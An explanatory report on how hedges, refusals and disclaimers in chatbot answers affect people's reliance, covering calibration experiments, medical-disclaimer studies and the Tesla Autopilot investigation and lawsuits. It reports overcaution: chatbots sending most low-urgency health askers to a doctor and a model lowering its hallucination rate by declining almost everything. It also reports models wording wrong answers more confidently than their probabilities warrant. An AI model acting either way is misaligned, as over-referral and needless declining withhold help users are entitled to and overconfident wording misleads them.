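With ordinary explanations, people did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the models' probabilities were a much better guide. They also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may account for some of this overestimation. To cover every level of confidence, Steyvers and colleagues included an unusually large number of questions the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o mini was right on 63 percent of the trivia that participants saw but on 85 percent of the larger set. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate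 its accuracy on the selected questions. The selection cannot explain the overestimation of PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the selected questions and the full set.

To produce the matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed them to 179 people regardless of the model's actual probability. They then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match that probability. In this subset, the average gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy fell from 26 to 15 percentage points for GPT-3.5, and by less for the other two models.

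This was a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot whose wording reliably followed its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give the best result on the same data, which makes the matched wording look somewhat better than it is. But the benefit does not depend entirely on that choice, because discrimination averaged 65 percent across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, compared with 59 percent for ordinary explanations.

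### Long answers and strong phrases

Across the three models, people were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar among people who evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass.

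A long answer may weaken the hedge at its start. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated trivia task in which people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people agreed with more than 70 percent of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" or a similar phrase. The tasks and wordings differ too much for a direct comparison, and the trivia figures appear to come from only about 25 responses per phrase. But the trivia task did not use real chatbot answers, while each medical hedge introduced a fluent paragraph with sources, which gave readers some reason to believe the answer despite the hedge.

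Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's prose sounds more confident than its probabilities warrant. First, models are trained on human preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Second, a model writes its explanation after selecting an answer, and produces text that makes that answer likely, much as people talk up a choice they have already made. If the second reason is right, the explanation will tend to support the answer whether or not it is correct, so a hedge has to come from a separate estimate of confidence. To do this, they prompted the model twice, once for the answer and its probability and once for text worded to match that probability.

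### When a well-placed hedge helps

When the wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues' participants were better at judging the AI's answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. For the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. With only the model's response and their own knowledge to go on, they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one.

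Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and hedges placed at random helped them. Access to another source may matter as much as the accuracy of the hedge. Such access becomes more important as models improve, because most hedged answers will then be right.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Its developer adds a hedge whenever confidence is low. With a reasonable cut-off, hedges might appear on five of the ten wrong answers and 14 of the 90 right ones. Hedges are much more common among wrong answers, yet nearly three-quarters of the hedged answers are right. A user who rejects all 19 and guesses instead will usually get fewer answers right than one who ignores the hedges. Looking up all 19 in a reliable source corrects five errors,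 but the other 14 searches are unnecessary.

A hedge on every answer would work as a disclaimer. If ten of 100 answers were wrong, the user would have to look up all 100 to correct the errors, and would probably stop looking. Models' own hedges may also be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt were poorly calibrated.

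### Errors without a hedge

When a chatbot hedges some of its answers, people may trust the unhedged ones more. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study reported that when the AI seemed confident, they "assumed he was correct most of the time". This is a sensible inference if the hedges appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, but it makes an unhedged wrong answer more misleading.

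Such errors can also damage trust in later answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions, each with a confidence percentage. They bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the result. One group saw useful percentages throughout. Another saw ten answers with useful percentages, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then 45 more with useful percentages.

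People who had seen the five confident errors bet an average of five cents and judged 78 percent of answers correctly, compared with seven cents and 89 percent in the first group. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the first group. A third group instead saw five right answers given with low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question, so seeing these answers reduced earnings nearly as much as seeing the confident errors.

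Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. A single error did not reduce bets by a statistically significant amount. People who saw five had largely recovered their ability to use the percentages to judge the answers by the last 20 questions. They were right 90 percent of the time, against 92 percent for people who had seen no confident errors, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8.

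The participants were right to become suspicious during the run of errors, and they had no way of knowing when it had ended. They lost out because they kept discounting a signal after it had become reliable again. The experiment used numbers, but a reader misled by several firmly worded answers may similarly stop paying attention to whether an answer is firm or hesitant. A developer who adds hedges therefore has to keep confident errors rare, or both the hedges and the answers will lose their value.

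### Guessing and declining in current models

A chatbot can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined.

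Rates can differ greatly even between models from one developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 51 percent of the time and otherwise declined. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 92 percent. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, the share of all questions on the test that a model answers correctly.

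The hallucination rate does not show how likely an answer is to be wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose one model gets 65 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 15. Its hallucination rate is 57 percent, and 24 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. Another gets 20 right and 8 wrong, and declines 72. Its rate is only 10 percent, but 29 percent of its answers are wrong. A model can get a very low rate by declining almost everything. In one of the firm's rankings, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, ahead of systems that answer far more questions correctly.

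The rate also doesn't show how a model words the answers it gives. A model that guesses often may clearly hedge each guess or state them all as fact. These would affect a reader very differently, but a measure that sorts responses only into right, wrong and declined cannot distinguish them. The test doesn't include any users, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers people would believe.

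Declining to answer prevents over-reliance on a wrong answer more reliably than hedging does, but it also withholds right answers. Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 52 percent of the time if its answer carried a first-person hedge and 65 percent of the time if they had no AI. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 89 percent of the time with the hedged answer and 78 percent without the AI. Declining would therefore have served them better than hedging only on questions where the AI was likely to be wrong about half the time or more. This comparison assumes that people whose chatbot declines do as well as people who never had one. Some might give up instead of searching for the answer, which would make declining less attractive.

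Both options depend on someone reading the response before acting on it. A model working as an agent may become unsure halfway through a task, and it can warn its user only if it stops to ask. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that agents repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help, and argues that the usual measures of calibration miss failures in these decisions.

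## Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers

Developers can add a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" without estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong, which a well-placed hedge requires. By 2025, however, several leading models had almost stopped including disclaimers. There is stronger evidence for this decline than for disclaimers having protected anyone.

### How often models included a disclaimer

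In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested models released between 2022 and 2025. They took 500 health questions from common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also paired 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions each with a simple question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to every model they were testing on that kind of material.

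Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a licensed medical professional and that its response should not replace professional advice. They searched for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and reviewed answers by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it does not mention the model's own limits.

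By this definition, 26.3 percent of the 2022 model's answers to health questions had a disclaimer. The average fell to 12.4 percent for models released in 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate for images fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The table compares an older model from each of four developers with its 2025 model. Most of the image figures are averages over the three kinds of image.

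| | Questions, older model | Questions, 2025 model | Images, older model | Images, 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0% (GPT-4.5) | 24.0% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0% (GPT-4.5) |
| xAI | 6% (Grok Beta) | 0% (Grok 3) | 15.9% (Grok Beta) | 0% (Grok 3) |
| Google | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 48.4% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 40.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 7.3% (Claude 3 Opus) | 1.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15–24% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

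The yearly averages depend heavily on which models they include. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, which added a disclaimer to 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety. If the 2024 figure is a plain average of that year's nine models, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of it, and the other eight averaged only about 1.3 percent. In that case, most models had nearly stopped adding disclaimers to their answers to health questions by 2024, a year earlier than the averages suggest.

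The 2025 average for images, 1.05 percent, is inconsistent with the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 26.9 percent of its answers about mammograms, 68.8 percent about chest X-rays and 26.0 percent about skin images. Including those rates brings the average for the four 2025 models to about 10 percent. Disclaimers on images had nearly disappeared from the other three developers' models, but Google's model still included them often.

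The decline is clearest within a single developer's models, where it cannot be due to a changing mix of companies. OpenAI's disclaimer rate for health questions fell from 26.3 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 percent with GPT-4, 14.7 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and zero with GPT-4.5. For mammograms, three successive versions of GPT-4o released in 2024 had rates of 11.7, 1.7 and 0 percent.

Sharma and colleagues could not determine what caused the decline, because developers do not publish how their models' safety features work. They also sent their questions through programming interfaces instead of the apps and websites that patients use, so they would have missed any permanent notice displayed under the conversation saying that the chatbot can make mistakes.

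### Fewer warnings from more accurate models

Models that interpreted images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 across all images. The correlation was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and was not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images. Newer models tend to be more accurate and include fewer disclaimers, so the correlation does not show that developers removed warnings because accuracy had improved.

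Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern because even a highly accurate model cannot replace professional advice. But if disclaimers are meant to correct overtrust, a more accurate model may need fewer of them. That depends on whether users' trust has risen faster than the models' accuracy, and the study did not measure trust.

The correlation is across models, so it does not show whether the remaining disclaimers appeared on wrong answers. Models included more disclaimers on high-risk images, such as malignant skin conditions, than on low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo's rate reached 52 percent for the mammograms most suggestive of cancer. But whether a disclaimer helps the patient depends on whether the model found or missed the cancer. Sharma and colleagues sorted the images by what they showed, not by the models' answers, so their results cannot separate these two cases.

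### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

Researchers who count advice to see a doctor get very different results from those who count disclaimers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) analysed 908 answers that four models gave in July 2025 to real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. Ninety-seven percent of the answers advised seeing a medical professional. Grok 3 never included a disclaimer in the study by Sharma and colleagues, but it gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89 percent of its answers in Reis's study.

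Both results can be correct. Reis recorded only the strongest safety message in each answer, so an answer with both a referral and a disclaimer counted only as a referral. The questions also differed, because Reis included only people who described their own symptoms and asked for guidance. A referral is a more natural response to them than to someone checking whether two medicines interact.

Referrals and disclaimers can affect trust differently. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the person must trust the chatbot enough to follow the referral, and a disclaimer in the same answer might weaken that trust when it is most useful. But a referral alone does not include a warning that the chatbot's diagnosis may be wrong, and a confident diagnosis may make seeing a doctor seem unnecessary.

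The referrals were more urgent for more serious cases. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked an explicit or urgent referral. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 also told most people with low-urgency questions to see a professional, even though the raters thought online advice was enough for these questions. Reis warns that such caution could lead to overuse of health services. Users could also learn that a chatbot recommends a doctor whatever they ask.

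Later tests found disclaimers more often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models through a web browser in November 2025. They found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of answers to 25 written questions about back pain, but in only 28 percent of answers to five cases with medical images. They counted statements such as "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor" as disclaimers. On the written questions, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek always included a disclaimer. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 36 percent, although Google's models had included the most disclaimers on images in the earlier study.

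Disclaimer rates can be high even under a narrow definition. For hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* counted only explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. GPT-4o included one in 96.9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 76.8 percent and Claude in 60.0 percent. Sharma and colleagues had found rates of only 1 to 2 percent for GPT-4o's answers about chest X-rays by late 2024. The wording of the prompts or the version of the model may account for the difference. The near-zero rates of early 2025 are therefore good evidence about the models and conditions tested, but not about every medical answer people receive. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

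### Warnings below Google's summaries

A disclaimer can also be present but hard to find. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (Gregory, the Guardian, 2026) reported that the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results showed no disclaimer when people first saw medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's version of the article, people had to click "Show more" and reach the end of the additional text to find, in a smaller, lighter font, an instruction to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and a warning that "AI responses may include mistakes."

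Google did not deny that the disclaimer appeared only there. A spokesperson said that the summaries frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate", and that it was inaccurate to suggest they did not encourage people to get professional advice. The dispute involves the same distinction as the conflicting studies. Google was describing referrals within the summary, while its critics wanted a prominent statement that the summary could be wrong.

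Sonali Sharma, who led the study of declining disclaimers, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page can reassure people enough that they stop reading before they reach the warning. That seems likely, but the Guardian's report includes no figures on how many people click "Show more" or what people do after seeing the warning. Google has since removed the summaries for some medical searches, but not all.

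Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, he also suggested that companies may drop disclaimers to win more trust and users. Both arguments hold only if disclaimers lower trust.

### Whether disclaimers reduce mistaken reliance

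*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this assumption with about 400 people and measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered, saw advice generated by GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers controlled the advice so that it was right about half the time on the LSAT questions.

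One group saw the unmodified advice. A second group saw a disclaimer after each piece of advice, reminding them to verify the information because the chatbot might not have all the details of their situation. A third group saw the advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted. The fourth group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the recommendation.

The table converts the published results into the rates used here, leaving out cases where a participant's first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, and the advice counts as wrong if following it would not have improved their estimate.

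| | Over-reliance, LSAT | Under-reliance, LSAT | Over-reliance, jars | Under-reliance, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only measure that reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. Highlighting and implicit answers reduced over-reliance more. People also rejected more good advice with these two measures, but the increases were not statistically significant. The disclaimer group was also the only one in which people gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

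This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The fall in over-reliance was at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), and the fall in under-reliance could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.2). The combined measure of appropriate reliance improved significantly (*p* = 0.04), but this was one of 36 comparisons Bo and colleagues made with the unmodified advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An LSAT question has five options, so someone who rejects wrong advice may still keep a wrong answer of their own.

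The disclaimer worked less well with the jars. Over-reliance fell by eight percentage points and under-reliance rose by six, but neither change was significant. If those changes are real, the disclaimer helps only when the advice is better than the user's own estimate in fewer than about 57 percent of disagreements. When Bo and colleagues counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, the disclaimer significantly reduced over-reliance, from 32 to 21 percent, but under-reliance rose from 53 to 61 percent.

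The difference between the tasks may come from how easily people could check the advice. A participant can reread a logic question and test the chatbot's argument against it, but cannot count beans hidden behind other beans. Random hedges had also helped people who could search the internet. However, participants who saw the disclaimer spent little more time on the advice than those who did not, so any checking it prompted was quick.

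A model can split its probability between two synonyms when either would be correct, or assign a high probability to every word of a false statement. This weakens the advantage that highlighting should have had from varying word to word. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words. People rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful, and it made them less confident. A plain disclaimer may work better than an uncertainty cue that does not identify errors.

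### What a medical disclaimer asks people to do

Most people cannot check a diagnosis by rereading it, so a medical disclaimer works best if it sends them to someone who can. Bickmore and colleagues (2021) found some evidence that disclaimers do this. In their test of voice assistants that gave medical advice, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting on the advice. However, the study measured stated intentions, and some people who intend to see a doctor may never make an appointment.

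Other experiments have found less effect. Reis describes the research as inconclusive and cites work suggesting that disclaimers alone hardly change what people think or do. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger et al., 2024) compared the effect of a disclaimer with that of a chatbot's style. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot could give false information did not change their trust, but an authoritative style raised it. Adding a disclaimer to confidently worded advice may therefore do little to reduce trust unless the wording changes too.

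These findings do not necessarily conflict. Someone can find a chatbot's explanation convincing and still check it with a doctor because the chatbot recommended doing so. A trust questionnaire would then show no effect from the disclaimer, even though the person was less likely to act on a wrong answer. The disclaimer's downside would be unnecessary appointments rather than rejected advice, and none of these experiments measured unnecessary appointments.

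### Whether people read a disclaimer as honesty

A disclaimer could also raise trust, because users may think a system that admits its limits is honest and so believe the rest of its output. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that this happens and that people also learn to overlook disclaimers, but the study provides little evidence for either claim.

Fifty-two people read short paragraphs about finance, health or AI and gave 378 sets of ratings. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted each paragraph and how much "the disclaimer" had influenced their opinion.

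| Disclaimer | Average rating of its influence (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small text at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold text at the end | 3.40 |

When a paragraph had no disclaimer, people still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier paragraphs, or may have chosen the middle of the scale because the question made no sense, so a rating of about three does not show that a disclaimer had moderate influence. Only the differences between placements are informative. The largest was 0.28 points, and placement had no statistically significant effect.

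The evidence that people overlooked banners is that paragraphs about AI were rated 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. With only about 40 ratings for each placement on that topic, chance could easily shift an average by 0.2 points, so these similar ratings do not show that people overlooked the banners. The study also did not track where people looked.

The claim about honesty comes from written comments. One respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This shows that a disclaimer can increase someone's confidence, but not that this is common or that it outweighs the caution other people feel. Testing the claim would require comparing trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, but Todkar reports comparisons of trust between topics and between persuasive and neutral wording. Participants'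 trust in the paragraphs was fairly high, averaging 3.94 out of 5, but this could be because the paragraphs were accurate.

Kim and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence against the claim, since hedges did not make the AI seem more honest. But a standing disclaimer may affect users differently from a hedge, and a larger experiment could still find that some users take it as a sign of quality. Those users would be mistaken, because a chatbot's honesty about making errors in general is not evidence that a particular answer is accurate.

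### Habituation

People tend to respond less to a signal they meet repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that habituation could weaken the effect of a fixed disclaimer over time, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Todkar's saw about ten paragraphs each, so neither study can show what happens after many more answers.

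Suppose a chatbot adds the same disclaimer to 100 health answers, five of which are wrong, and the user discovers one of the errors. To that user, 99 of the 100 warnings seem unnecessary. Four of those 99 were justified, but the user cannot learn this without finding the other errors. Medical errors are often hard to notice because many complaints improve on their own, whatever the chatbot recommended.

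A user who sees the same disclaimer on every answer may stop noticing it, or may still notice it but conclude that it carries no information about the answer. Changing its colour, position or wording might restore attention in the first case. It would not help for long in the second, because the user is right that the disclaimer is uninformative. Developers would have to show it less often and place it where errors are more likely. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high.

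Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. Habituation makes it hard to do both, since users who have learned to skip routine disclaimers may also skip the serious ones. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), on conversational navigation assistants, warns that constant expressions of uncertainty may not only tire users of warnings but also reduce their trust in reliable answers.

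The models' written recommendations on back pain were 88.4 percent accurate, and most of these answers had a disclaimer. When the models interpreted scans without a clinical history, they averaged only 1.7 out of 4 for diagnosis, yet disclaimers were much rarer in the image cases. There were only five image cases, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult, and in three the models were asked for a radiology report, a format in which a disclaimer may seem out of place. But if models are generally less reliable with images, developers could start by reserving a prominent warning for answers about them. Even if the wording never changed, users would know from seeing the warning that this kind of answer is more likely to be wrong.

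## Tesla Autopilot: its name, its warnings and its recall

A company's other messages to customers can also weaken its warnings. Tesla told drivers to supervise its driver-assistance system at all times, but named the system Autopilot. Tesla added warnings and checks to about two million cars after regulators spent more than two years examining crashes in which drivers failed to react.

### What the system did and what it asked of drivers

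Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusted to traffic. This made it a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Drivers may stop watching only at Level 3 and above, and at Level 3 only under limited conditions.

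Autopilot required drivers to occasionally apply a little steering to show that they were engaged, according to *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020). This check can detect a hand on the wheel, but a driver can pass it while looking at a phone.

Tesla's marketing made the driver's job sound easier than it was. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) describes website text from May 2021 that advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and promised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's lawyer later told a hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).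 Drivers could have received both messages. Someone who has read that supervision is required may still decide, after weeks of smooth driving with Autopilot, that the rule is a formality.

### What the crash records showed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. It widened the investigation in June 2022 to examine how Autopilot might undermine drivers' supervision, according to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports results for 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially thought to be in use.

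| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully engaged or irrelevant, or cause unclear | 377 | 15 |

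The frontal crashes give the clearest evidence of inattention. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. In 59 of these, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so the steering check had not ensured that they were watching the road.

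NHTSA blamed the design of the system as well as the drivers. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver overrode it. Competing systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to overestimate the system, whereas competitors used words such as "assist" or "team".

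In the 111 crashes that followed an accidental override, drivers may have thought the car was still steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. A general warning about Autopilot's limits would have done little to help these drivers, who needed to know immediately that Autosteer was off.

### What crash records cannot show about trust

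The Washington Times (2024) quoted NHTSA's conclusion that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. But NHTSA inferred those expectations mainly from what drivers did. A driver who brakes late may trust the car too much, but may also be tired, bored or distracted for reasons unrelated to Autopilot. NHTSA's crash analysis gives no comparable figures for drivers who were steering for themselves.

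Crash records also leave out drivers who were paying attention and avoided a crash. Suppose Autopilot fails to react to 1,000 obstacles. In 950 cases the driver brakes in time, and in the other 50 the driver isn't watching and crashes. If a new warning halved the number of drivers who weren't watching, there would be 25 crashes, but investigators would still find that every driver who crashed hadn't been watching the road. The 82 percent figure therefore cannot show how common overtrust was, or whether a later warning reduced it.

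Investigators would need the number of crashes per mile driven on Autopilot to detect an improvement, and NHTSA found that the data needed to calculate it were incomplete. The crashes reported automatically to Tesla are mostly those in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Crash records also don't show under-reliance, such as drivers leaving the system off when it would have helped them.

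### The recall and the inquiry into it

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in the filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla nevertheless made clear in the filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's findings.

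Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to bring in their cars. A passage quoted by Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, describes measures for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or who approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility would eventually lose access to Autosteer, even if they trusted it as much as before.

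NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the agency's concerns as misuse, confusion about which mode the car was in, and use on roads Tesla had not designed the system for. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that the driver could easily reverse it. Drivers who overtrust a system the most are probably the least likely to turn on an extra check.

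NHTSA also tested updated cars. In its letter to Tesla, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency reported that with the camera covered, warnings began no differently than before the update. This suggests that a driver could avoid any improvement in the timing of warnings by covering the camera.

The same letter cited at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That count doesn't show whether the update reduced the crash rate, which also depends on how far updated cars had travelled on Autopilot. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99 percent) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures don't show whether drivers paid more attention.

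### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, a man drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that the driver had Autopilot on and was bending down to pick up his phone.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in damages over a fatal Autopilot crash, $200 million of it punitive. The jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault, according to Ifeng. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer had argued that Tesla's choice of the term Autopilot showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports"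 it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed, and several organisations filed briefs supporting it. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also backs Tesla, filed its brief in July and afterwards listed the appeal as pending.

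The verdict is weak evidence about overtrust in general, because the jury had to divide responsibility for one crash, and people also reach for their phones in cars without Autopilot. Judging how much the name contributed would require knowing what the same driver would have done if the system had a different name.

### California's case against the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, a charge that did not require it to explain any particular crash. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge agreed, finding that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced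 the penalty, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term.

The California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which puts a standing disclaimer in the product name, next to the claim it qualifies.

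Tesla also sued the DMV in February 2026 to overturn the ruling. It complained that the regulator had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser without proving that consumers had been misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. In a separate case in October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

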